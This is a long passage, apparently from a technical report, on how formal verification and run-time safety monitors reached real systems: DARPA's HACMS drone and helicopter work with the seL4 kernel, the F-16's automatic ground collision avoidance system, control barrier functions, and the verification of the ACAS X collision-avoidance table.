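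Fisher and colleagues reported that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven. The team spent nine more on the proof tools and methods. The proof ran to 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of C. The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines, so proving all of it at the same rate would have taken about 96 person-years. That figure is rough because kernels are unusually hard to verify. Their parts depend closely on one another, and even stating what a correct kernel does takes many pages. The CompCert compiler, by comparison, took only three person-years. Still, the estimate shows why isolation was so useful. The engineers did not have to prove anything about Linux, because the kernel limited the damage Linux could do.

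For the quadcopter as a whole, the researchers proved three properties:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that depend on misusing memory do not work.
- The aircraft discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- Any well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

Without the third property, a drone could satisfy the second by ignoring every message. None of the three helps when someone jams the radio, because the messages never arrive.

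### The Red Team's results and the date of the flight

After the first phase, the Red Team spent six weeks on the rebuilt quadcopter and failed to break in. At that point the aircraft still lacked some of its original functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation between waypoints. For the second phase, DARPA made the test harder by giving the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment of both aircraft. The team destroyed the quadcopter's camera application during a flight but could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. The helicopter also flew with the new software, 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

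The best-known test was an attack on the helicopter in flight with a pilot on board. Some accounts date it to 2014 and others to the end of the programme. Klein and colleagues, who supplied the kernel, wrote that it took place in February 2017 at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. Trade reports from the time support that date. In May 2016 the final flight test was still scheduled for early 2017, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). In August 2017, McKenna's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* reported that it had taken place earlier that year.

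The earlier date probably comes from a different milestone. *SMACCM*, the project timeline of the seL4 group Trustworthy Systems, has the kernel running on the helicopter's platform in March 2014 but records a successful flight with it only in July 2015. The sources also disagree on a smaller point, the crew, with DARPA's case study mentioning two test pilots and Klein and colleagues only one safety pilot. During the 2017 flight the attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

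### What the proofs left out

No one proved that either aircraft would make safe decisions. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it wrong to restrict in advance what a military operator might need to do. Applied to the stopping car, their proofs would show that only the driver can command it, but not that it stops before the wall.

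Even for security, the team had no single proof covering the whole system. Klein and colleagues said the link between their theorems and the overall security analysis was still informal. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

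The Red Team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), described an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but also recorded vulnerabilities in the finished vehicles. Some came from radio communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme early on. Others arose when people who were not experts in the tools overestimated the guarantees they had.

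The most instructive failures were in the specifications. In the third phase, the air team added a geofence, software that overrides other commands to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues reported that the helicopter's version had a proof of correctness. Yet Draper found a geofence violation on one of the air platforms and gave it as an example of a specification that did not match what the designers wanted. The testers could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its designers had poorly modelled its ability to slow down. The stopping-car proof has the same weakness, since a car on ice may slow down less quickly than the proof assumes.

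These findings make some official claims look too broad. Fisher wrote that the Red Team could not disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the first, and DARPA's case study says that nobody has yet hacked the system. The final Red Team assessment that Cofer and colleagues quoted supports a narrower claim, that the testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the final verified components. That is still an impressive result, because the testers were skilled attackers who had studied the source code.

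### What reached users

Fisher and her co-managers hoped that military buyers would demand proofs in their contracts. Companies would then have to learn the methods to win the work, and could later use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps. But Congress only directed the Defense Department to study formal languages and the tools from programmes such as HACMS, in section 1657(c)(3) of the defence authorisation act named after John McCain. The section did not require anyone to use them.

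During the last phase, the researchers also worked with military programmes on small ground robots, self-driving transport vehicles, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites. Each study ended with a report on which HACMS tools might help, and some included a small demonstration. The studies fell short of transfer as defined earlier, but they introduced the tools to potential users.

The kernel itself did better. Its developers made it open source in 2014. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) reports that by 2020 it was part of a secure communication device approved for defence use up to the "secret" level, which is the clearest case of transfer on this list. A device for connecting military networks of different classifications was being evaluated, and companies were using the kernel to develop medical devices, self-driving cars and industrial controls. HACMS was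 only partly responsible, since Heiser and colleagues attributed the kernel's wider use to the open-source release.

In 2025, Collins Aerospace, whose predecessor Rockwell Collins had led the HACMS air team, still needed to do more engineering before it could use the seL4 kernel in a new product. Its engineers planned to run their autonomy software on seL4, but the software needed several processor cores and the kernel's support for them was unfinished. They decided to start with one part of the software on seL4 and keep the rest in the laboratory.

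The evidence on adoption across the armed forces is mixed. In a May 2026 talk, *Provable Security*, Forrest Shull, a Pentagon official responsible for software, counted more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods to military acquisition programmes. His slides did not show how many led to software in daily use. GAO's auditors had already found that the department's figures lacked this distinction. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an Army article whose lead author advised DARPA's director, called the successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

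DARPA therefore went back to paying for adoption. In June 2025 it announced the first project in its Capstone programme, which applies the tools to weapons already in service. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The Navy, Army and NASA were to follow with other systems. Each project lasts about two years, and DARPA shares the cost with the service involved. The partners want to measure how much security the tools add, what they cost, and how much time and expertise they require. They also hope to shorten testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for a typical software upgrade.

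The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected less technical and cultural resistance there. That is sensible for a first attempt, but the results may be better than they would be on an older aircraft or in a less willing organisation.

### Why adoption took so long

Shull gave four reasons. Government and industry have too few people with the right skills, managers assume that the methods cost too much and take too long, no clear policy rewards anyone for using them, and fitting the tools into existing development takes specialists. Fisher and her colleagues had listed several of the same obstacles in 2017, citing a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They also pointed to the lack of liability, because a software company has less reason to pay for a proof that would prevent errors if it does not have to pay for the damage they cause.

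Shull called the belief in prohibitive costs a misconception. He reported that a Pentagon assessment in 2025 had found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in one product. Klein and colleagues had gone further, saying their approach could cost less than traditional testing. The eleven person-years spent on seL4 do not contradict them, because later users can adopt the kernel without paying for its original proof. But those users still have to divide up their own software, rewrite the critical parts and satisfy their certifiers. The manager of another programme cannot work out the cost of that work from one favourable assessment.

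The defence market gives suppliers little reason to find out for themselves. In a speech reported by Aviation Week, DARPA's then director, Stefanie Tompkins, told aircraft-maintenance companies that enough of the technology was ready for real use, but that the agency had not worked out how to "blanket the community". She compared the problem to herd immunity. The comparison also suggests an economic difficulty, because a supplier that secures its component bears the cost, while other parts of the aircraft gain some protection.

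Lighter methods have spread more easily. Fisher and colleagues cited a Facebook tool that checks each change to a program in under ten minutes. It proves only that certain kinds of error are absent, but developers can use it without interrupting their work. When an Amazon engineer wanted colleagues to try a method for checking designs, he called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" because he feared the usual name would put them off.

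Shull now proposes five levels of assurance along these lines. At the lowest level, a contractor supplies an automatically extracted description of the system's structure. Higher levels add descriptions of valid inputs, evidence of memory safety and proofs of selected properties. The highest requires proofs of correctness and of security against defined threats. In May 2026, DARPA's *RFI* (2026) asked outside experts for ideas on such levels. AI systems that write proofs may also reduce the shortage of skilled people.

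### Did the test do more than papers would have?

Defenders of DARPA's model could argue that the Red Team achieved more than further publications would have, and there is good evidence for this on the engineering side. The first assessment gave the researchers a list of real weaknesses to work on, and later rounds exposed many more that they removed before the final delivery. The testers also found the geofence and braking problems, which checking the proofs against the same specifications would not have revealed. A journal reviewer could have questioned the braking model but would not normally have had a vehicle to test it on.

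The test also produced a story that people outside the field could understand, and that story probably had more effect on politicians than a 480,000-line proof would have. Mills and colleagues recounted how Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, flew in a self-flying Black Hawk in July 2024 and afterwards asked how to protect such aircraft from hackers. Tompkins told her about HACMS, which had ended seven years earlier.

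The comparison is not clean, however, because DARPA supplied money, Boeing's engineers and the test all at once, so nobody can say how much the test contributed by itself. Earlier publications were also essential, since the published proofs of seL4 and CompCert helped persuade DARPA that the programme could succeed. The agency paid the testers and decided what they could attack, and six weeks without a break-in is limited evidence about what a hostile state could do in six years. DARPA later invited anyone at the 2021 DEF CON hackers' convention to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. That result makes the choice of testers less of a concern, at least for that aircraft.

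The test was less useful for persuading buyers to act, because it measured only whether hackers could get in. The manager of a weapons programme also needed to know how much the work would cost and how long it would delay delivery. DARPA addressed this in 2025 with a second scheme, the accelerator. Fisher presented it to industry after returning to the agency and before moving to Britain's ARIA. It offers toolmakers and defence contractors seed money for 18-month projects, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. As in HACMS, hackers attack a system before and after the companies rebuild it. The companies must now also document the retrofit, and the second assessment measures how much effort it took.

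## Run-time safety monitors, from a research design to fighter aircraft

On the HACMS helicopter, Boeing's engineers left Linux unverified and relied on a small verified kernel to limit the damage Linux could do. Control engineers use a similar design, called run-time assurance, to control motion. They let a complex controller steer the machine, even if nobody can prove much about it, and add a simple trusted monitor that overrides the controller before the machine leaves the safe region. By its maker's count, one such monitor has saved 13 people flying the F-16 fighter.

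### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A switching rule checks the machine's state at regular intervals and hands control to the backup while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe.

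For the stopping car, the complex controller could be any driving software, and the backup is full braking. The car can recover as long as d ≥ v²/(2b). The switching rule runs only once every T seconds, so it needs the longer inequality from Selvaraj and colleagues. At 20 metres per second, it switches at about 42.8 metres instead of 40. Engineers have to prove only that the brakes, the inequality and the switch work together, so they can replace the driving software every week without redoing the proof.

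Sha made an economic case for the design in a 2001 article. Engineers sometimes try to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the results by vote. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarised Sha's argument that splitting a budget this way can make a system less reliable, and that a simple, dependable core that handles the critical functions helps most.

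A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a program of complexity C, built with effort E, works with probability e^(−C/E). With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works about 90 per cent of the time. If three teams split the same effort, each version works only 74 per cent of the time, and a majority vote is right about 83 per cent of the time, even if the versions fail independently. If half the effort instead goes into a backup one-tenth as complex, the backup works 98 per cent of the time, and safety no longer depends on the complicated program as long as the switch works too.

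Aircraft engineers had already used this idea case by case. On some aircraft, they certify the autopilot to the highest safety level, but certify the more complicated guidance system that commands it only to a lower one. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, treated Simplex as a general recipe for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

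The US Defense Department sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, so military money paid for the early work. One result was a technical report by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. The title suggests an industrial use, upgrading software without endangering the plant it runs. The NSF later supported Sha's research at the University of Illinois.

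Some of that later research addressed a weakness in the original design. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha pointed out that Simplex copes well with faulty software but may not work after a physical failure, because the failure changes how the machine moves and the backup was built for the undamaged machine. Similarly, a backup that stops the car may not work on ice, because ice changes how the car brakes.

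### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows the same pattern as Simplex, with the pilot as the complex controller that nobody can verify. It did not come from Sha's work; the US Air Force's research laboratory began studying it in 1984, about a decade before the 1995 report.

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. *Symposium presents case study in saving lives* (Mayer, 2010) reports that this type of accident killed 69 people and destroyed 87 F-16s between 1979 and 2010. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot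 respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the warnings so annoying that some switched them off.

Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer works out the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which gives a two-dimensional outline of the ground. The computer also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), by NASA's project manager, divides this path into three phases. The aircraft briefly continues as it was, then rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and finally climbs away in a straight line. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, its load and the available thrust. If the predicted path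 would touch the outline, the autopilot starts the recovery, then returns control to the pilot.

In Sha's terms, the 5 g pull-up is the backup, and the recoverable states are those from which it would clear the terrain. A fixed minimum altitude would be a poor substitute. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft making an ideal 5 g pull-up loses about 450 metres of height from a 45-degree dive but only about 24 metres from a 10-degree dive, not counting height lost while reacting and rolling level. An altitude limit high enough for the steep dive would therefore interrupt much ordinary low flying. The height lost also grows with the square of the speed, like the car's stopping distance.

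The engineers instead measured the margin as "available reaction time", which is how long the aircraft could stay on its present course before it would be too late to recover. Auto GCAS takes over when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain.

In May 2016, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out and his F-16 went into a 55-degree supersonic dive. His instructor shouted over the radio but got no answer. The aircraft's automatic safety system rolled it level and raised its nose as the student regained consciousness, according to Service to America Medals' *Mark Skoog*, a profile of the NASA engineer who had worked on the technology since the 1980s.

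### Why the system waits so long

Skoog's first rule was to do no harm, so the system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The second was not to impede the pilot's mission, and the third was to prevent collisions. Someone designing a safety monitor from a proof would probably put preventing collisions first. Skoog's order had a practical reason, which is that pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent crashes while it is off.

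To find out what pilots would accept, the team had them fly towards terrain at many speeds and angles and pull up when they were as close as they were comfortable getting. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the pilots then rated their anxiety, so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to the last possible moment for a recovery. An automatic recovery inside that period would not bother them, because they would already have pulled up.

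The engineers called this period the nuisance budget, and the system's combined error had to fit within it. In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 265 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. If the errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot added up to more than that, the system would have to interfere with normal flying or risk acting too late. So the flight tests measured how much each one contributed to the total.

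Lyons and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that the absence of false alarms did the most to win their trust. The pilots also liked that the aircraft pulled up much as they would have, and that their display showed two arrowheads that move together as a recovery approaches. The study was qualitative and the test pilots were experienced, so pilots in an ordinary squadron might rank these reasons differently. The researchers also worried that pilots would trust the system too much. A pilot who expects the computer to pull up every time may fly lower and harder than before, and the arrowheads show him how much room he has left.

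The stopping-car rule would interrupt too often to meet the F-16's standards, because it always assumes that the driving software is about to accelerate as hard as possible. The Air Force accepted a weaker guarantee in return for fewer interruptions. The engineers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the types of accident on record, and supported this figure with simulation and flight tests rather than a proof.

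The tests were still extensive, and Air Combat Command counted 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in the programme that ended in 2010. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about one in 550, with 95 per cent confidence. The sample was not quite fair, because Skoog's plan for tests over smooth terrain started with at least four seconds of reaction time left and never went below 1.5 seconds on the most realistic accident profiles. The engineers relied on simulation for the last second.

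### Thirty years to reach the squadrons

In 1995, Auto GCAS prevented the loss of the Air Force's experimental F-16, but the Air Force did not start fitting it to operational aircraft until September 2014. In 2001, an F-16 without the system hit the ground, killing test pilot Major Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the commander of George's old squadron said an automatic recovery could have saved them.

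The technology explains only part of the delay. Funding from different agencies came and went, and when American money ran out at one point, Skoog persuaded Sweden to support the work. Sue Payton, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Service to America Medals that pilots also resisted at first because they disliked handing over the controls and expected needless alerts. FlightGlobal once reported that Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, had wrongly told the magazine that the system was no longer going ahead. General Donald Hoffman, whose command bought equipment, called the affair a lesson in winning over "perhaps an unwilling customer".

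The project restarted under pressure from the Pentagon, which wanted to cut accidents by up to 75 per cent. Flying into the ground was among the main causes. In 2005 the Pentagon's safety council brought together the Air Force laboratory, the fighter command, Lockheed Martin and NASA. In slides arguing against delay, Skoog claimed a return of 23 to 1 and counted five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented. A separate analysis, which Air Combat Command credits with winning approval, found that each dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost three, but either would have more than justified a software update.

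Older F-16s had to wait longer because their flight-control computers were analogue and had no software to update. The Air Force had expected to install the system on the newer F-35 around 2024, but the tests finished in 2018 and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gave June 2019 as the planned start. Adoption became much quicker once F-16 pilots had shown that they would leave the system switched on.

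In the latest count, from 2 December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). She was announcing an Israeli order worth tens of millions of dollars, and her company has an interest in a high number. Still, 12 aircraft in 12 years is well below the old loss rate of nearly three a year, so the figure does not look inflated. It excludes crashes that the system failed to prevent, as well as an F-22 that recovered from a 600-mile-an-hour dive over Alaska. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* described that recovery as the only fully confirmed rescue of a stealth fighter.

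Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. It has already saved more than 10 people. Other countries now want it too. After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation, and the two sides have been testing new software since July, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

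This meets the earlier definition of transfer to a fielded product, and the people who had to use the product helped write its specification.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a private standards organisation, also published a standard for this pattern, F3269, in 2017 to help designers of unmanned aircraft use functions too complex for conventional certification. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general and put the term "run-time assurance" in the title. The standard describes a safety monitor that watches the complex function, and a switch that hands control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches the limits of safe behaviour. Designers then concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

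F3269 has a personal link to the F-16 through Skoog, who went on to study how NASA could apply it to a highly autonomous aircraft. The standard supplies an architecture but leaves the hard numbers to the designer. Someone building a delivery drone must still work out which states are recoverable, how large the sensor errors are, and how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Companies follow a standard like this voluntarily unless a regulator or customer requires it, so we can't infer from its publication how many aircraft have such a monitor.

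### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the complex controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. University researchers have increasingly preferred a method that intervenes by degrees, the control barrier function. The designer chooses a formula h that measures how much safety margin is left, so that h ≥ 0 means the machine is safe. The controller may then do anything it likes, as long as

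dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer picks. In words, h may fall no faster than αh. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. Even if the controller always uses its full allowance, h only decays as e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without crossing it.

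For the stopping car, the natural choice is the distance left over after braking:

h = d − v²/(2b).

The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed v changes at the acceleration a, which is negative when the car brakes. So

dh/dt = −v − va/b.

Putting this into the condition gives −v − va/b ≥ −αh, and solving for a (for a moving car) gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With b = 5, v = 20 and α = 1 again, a car 50 metres from the wall needs 40 metres to stop, so h = 10 and the limit on acceleration is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5. The car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 60 metres the limit is zero, so the car may coast but not accelerate. At 40 metres h is zero and the limit is −5, which is full braking. As long as h is not negative, the required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver.

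A safety filter applies this limit to whatever command arrives from the main controller. It picks the a that minimises

(a − a_requested)²

among all values that satisfy the inequality, so it changes the command as little as possible. If the driving software asks to accelerate at 1 m/s² when the limit is −2.5, the filter substitutes −2.5. If the software is already braking at 4 m/s², the filter leaves it alone. With a single command this amounts to taking the smaller of two numbers. A robot with several motors has several commands to adjust together, and the problem becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that a small computer can often solve many times a second.

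α determines how early the filter steps in. With α = 2, the car 50 metres from the wall could still coast, while with α = 0.5 it would have to brake at 3.75 m/s². A very large α leaves the controller almost free until h is nearly zero and then requires full braking, much like a Simplex switch. A small α is gentler on passengers, but an F-16 pilot would probably find such early interventions a nuisance.

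Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer in Stuttgart introduced the term "control barrier function" in 2007. The popular form, which uses a quadratic program, came from Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle, Paulo Tabuada and their colleagues in the United States, who used adaptive cruise control as an early example. In their papers, they acknowledge linked awards to their universities from the NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems programme. Open calls suit this kind of work, since the researchers chose the problem themselves and other laboratories could adopt a short formula without asking anyone or maintaining a large tool.

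Its commercial record is much shorter. Ames co-founded a company, 3Laws, that sells robot safety software based on the method. But no control barrier function has a public safety record close to that of Auto GCAS, and there was still little evidence of routine industrial use in 2026. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) apply the method to ground collision avoidance in the F-16. They adapt the barrier to the flight conditions because, in their view, earlier research had neglected false alarms. The Air Force had treated avoiding false alarms as a central requirement more than 15 years earlier.

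### Where the guarantee runs out

The formula for the car works because h accounts for braking. Finding such an h is often the hardest part. The obvious first attempt, h = d, fails because how fast the distance changes depends on the current speed and not on the acceleration, so the condition does not limit the commanded acceleration.

Altunkaya and Ozkol built on a common remedy, the exponential control barrier function, which also restricts the higher rates of change. For the car, one version of it gives the limit a ≤ d − 2v. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second the limit is zero, so the filter would let the car coast when it needs full braking. The mathematics is correct only for a car with unlimited brakes. A designer must therefore check that the machine can always stay within the filter's limits, which is harder for robots with more joints and for drones in wind.

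A wrong model does as much damage here as it did to the braking proof. If ice cuts the available braking to 1 m/s² and the filter still assumes 5, it will command only 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres, although the car now needs 200 metres to stop. A wrong measurement is less dramatic but harder to notice. If the sensor places the wall 5 metres too far away, the filter will only keep the car from passing that false position, and the car may hit the real wall at up to 7 metres per second. Designers can subtract a margin from h for such errors, as long as they know how large the errors can get.

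The condition also has to hold continuously, but a real filter checks it only at intervals. The car can use up margin between checks, as it could with the faulty braking rule, so the designer needs a further allowance for T.

### Why monitors were adopted first

A monitor needs a much smaller specification than the controller it watches. The Air Force only had to specify a path that would clear the ground, not define good flying. Nearly all pilots want to avoid crashing, so the specification caused little argument about values. To prove that the complex controller is safe, engineers need a precise account of everything it might do, and they may have to redo the work each time someone changes it. This is very difficult when the controller is a neural network, which is why researchers have built monitors for those too.

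Auto GCAS was also cheap to try. Newer F-16s already had the navigation equipment, digital flight controls and enough memory for a map, so the Air Force could add the system as software. Its benefits were easy to understand because each rescue saved a pilot and produced a flight recording, whereas a proof that prevents a fault produces no event its supporters can point to. The Service to America Medals profile reports that the first rescue, within weeks of installation, changed many minds.

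A monitor was the only option for the F-16, because nobody could have proved a theorem about the pilot. The case therefore does not show that monitors are better than proofs. Auto GCAS also reached the squadrons without a complete proof, on the strength of 1,670 test recoveries and two decades of earlier flying, so it is better evidence for the architecture than for formal verification. It took thirty years, which is a long time given that its specification was so simple and so many deaths were avoidable.

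The design also depends on having a manoeuvre that is nearly always safe, such as pulling up when a fighter is close to the ground. Burns noted that a heavily loaded transport aircraft may be unable to climb over the mountains ahead and might have to turn away instead. When the danger is another aircraft, the laboratory's system must choose among nine manoeuvres and coordinate its choice with the other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credited the ground system with saving ten aircraft, but the version that protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft was still awaiting transfer at the time.

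## Aircraft collision avoidance: verified algorithms in aviation standards

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, paid for a new collision avoidance system called ACAS X, which tells airline pilots when to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. NASA built a related system for drones, called DAIDALUS. In both cases, researchers proved theorems while the design or the standard could still change, and the engineers responsible for it received the results.

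### From hand-written rules to a table of costs

In 1986 an airliner collided with another aircraft over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required an onboard warning system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). By 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft carried it, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007).

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and assumes the pilot will respond to advice after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how these rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot obeyed an air traffic controller and descended into an aircraft whose pilot was following TCAS. The rules did not allow the system to reverse its advice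 in time. TCAS also gives many needless warnings, and in some situations more than 80 per cent of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

Kochenderfer and his co-authors worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose air traffic division dates from 1970, when it began its first FAA task (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2022). They replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a numerical penalty for every step. In ACAS X, a state records the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The actions are to issue an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb", or to issue none. The probabilities describe how aircraft tend to move and how quickly pilots react.

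The best action in state s is the one that gives the lowest expected cost J(s), where

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

Here c is the immediate cost of action a, and the sum is the probability-weighted average cost of the states s′ that might follow. A computer solves this backwards, starting at the moment of possible collision, where the cost of each state is known, and working out the best action one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. This covers more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the best advisory in the table.

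The designers use costs to specify what they want from the system. A near-collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one, with further costs for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision costs 10,000 and an advisory 10. If an advisory would cut the risk of a near-collision from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is 50 without the advisory and 20 with it, so the system issues it. If the advisory would cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, the expected cost is 10 without it and 12 with it, so the system issues nothing, even though the advisory would make a near-collision five times less likely. The designers of Auto GCAS made the same trade-off between safety and nuisance, but here it is expressed as a number that anyone on the project can inspect and change.

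Some of the resulting advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be best to wait a moment to see which ends up higher, because an early guess might have to be reversed.

The team adjusted the system over six rounds of simulation, with experts reviewing the results of each. TCAS left about 9 per cent of the risk that aircraft would face without a collision avoidance system, while ACAS X left about 5 per cent and gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS, because its model did not include such approaches. The Air Current, a trade publication, has since reported 65 per cent fewer nuisance alerts and a 20 per cent lower risk of collision. These figures may differ because later tuning gave priority to reducing alerts, or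 because the two comparisons used different test cases.

### Checking 648 billion entries

A table this large is hard to check by testing, since any entry could be wrong. The FAA therefore also paid a group from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins, including André Platzer, to analyse ACAS X while Lincoln Laboratory and its partners were still developing it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the thirteenth version in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

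They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For every advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of situations in which following the advisory prevents a near-collision. Take a pilot who must climb at a rate u, starts from a vertical speed v below u, and accelerates upwards at a. After t seconds the aircraft has gained at least

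z(t) = vt + at²/2

until it reaches the rate u, and

z(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a)

from then on. If the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level, the advisory is safe as long as the intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and approach head-on at a combined 800 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the model assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The aircraft gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach the required rate, then climbs the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds. In those 5.6 seconds the gap closes by about 4,400 feet, so the advisory is safe from about 4,900 feet away if the pilot reacts at once. Each second of delay adds at least 800 feet to that distance. The model is stricter still, because it assumes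 the pilot may accelerate up or down at a third of gravity during the delay.

Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that no near-collision can occur in their model if the system gives only advisories that are safe in this sense. As with the stopping car, the proof means that a calculation on the current state can replace a check of every possible future. They could then do that calculation for all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid points in the table, leaving out only one advisory for encounters with several aircraft.

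With a three-second delay, 97.7 per cent of the entries were either safe or covered situations in which no advisory could guarantee safety. In the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion entries, the table's advice failed the test although another advisory would have passed. The 2.3 per cent is not the real system's failure rate, because the pilot in the model follows the same advice forever, while the real system can change its advice a second later.

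In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore asked the more useful question of whether a later advisory could still keep the aircraft safely apart. The computation took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what they assumed about pilots. In the remaining cases, the analysis could not guarantee that a later advisory would keep the aircraft safely apart, although a better initial advisory would have guaranteed it.

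One of the 2015 counterexamples shows how sensible advice can cause a near-collision. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another is 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead, descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds, but by then they will have passed each other's height and be 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys gains another 155 feet while levelling off. By the time the aircraft meet, the intruder has descended 1,111 feet and is only about 66 feet below, which counts as a near-collision.

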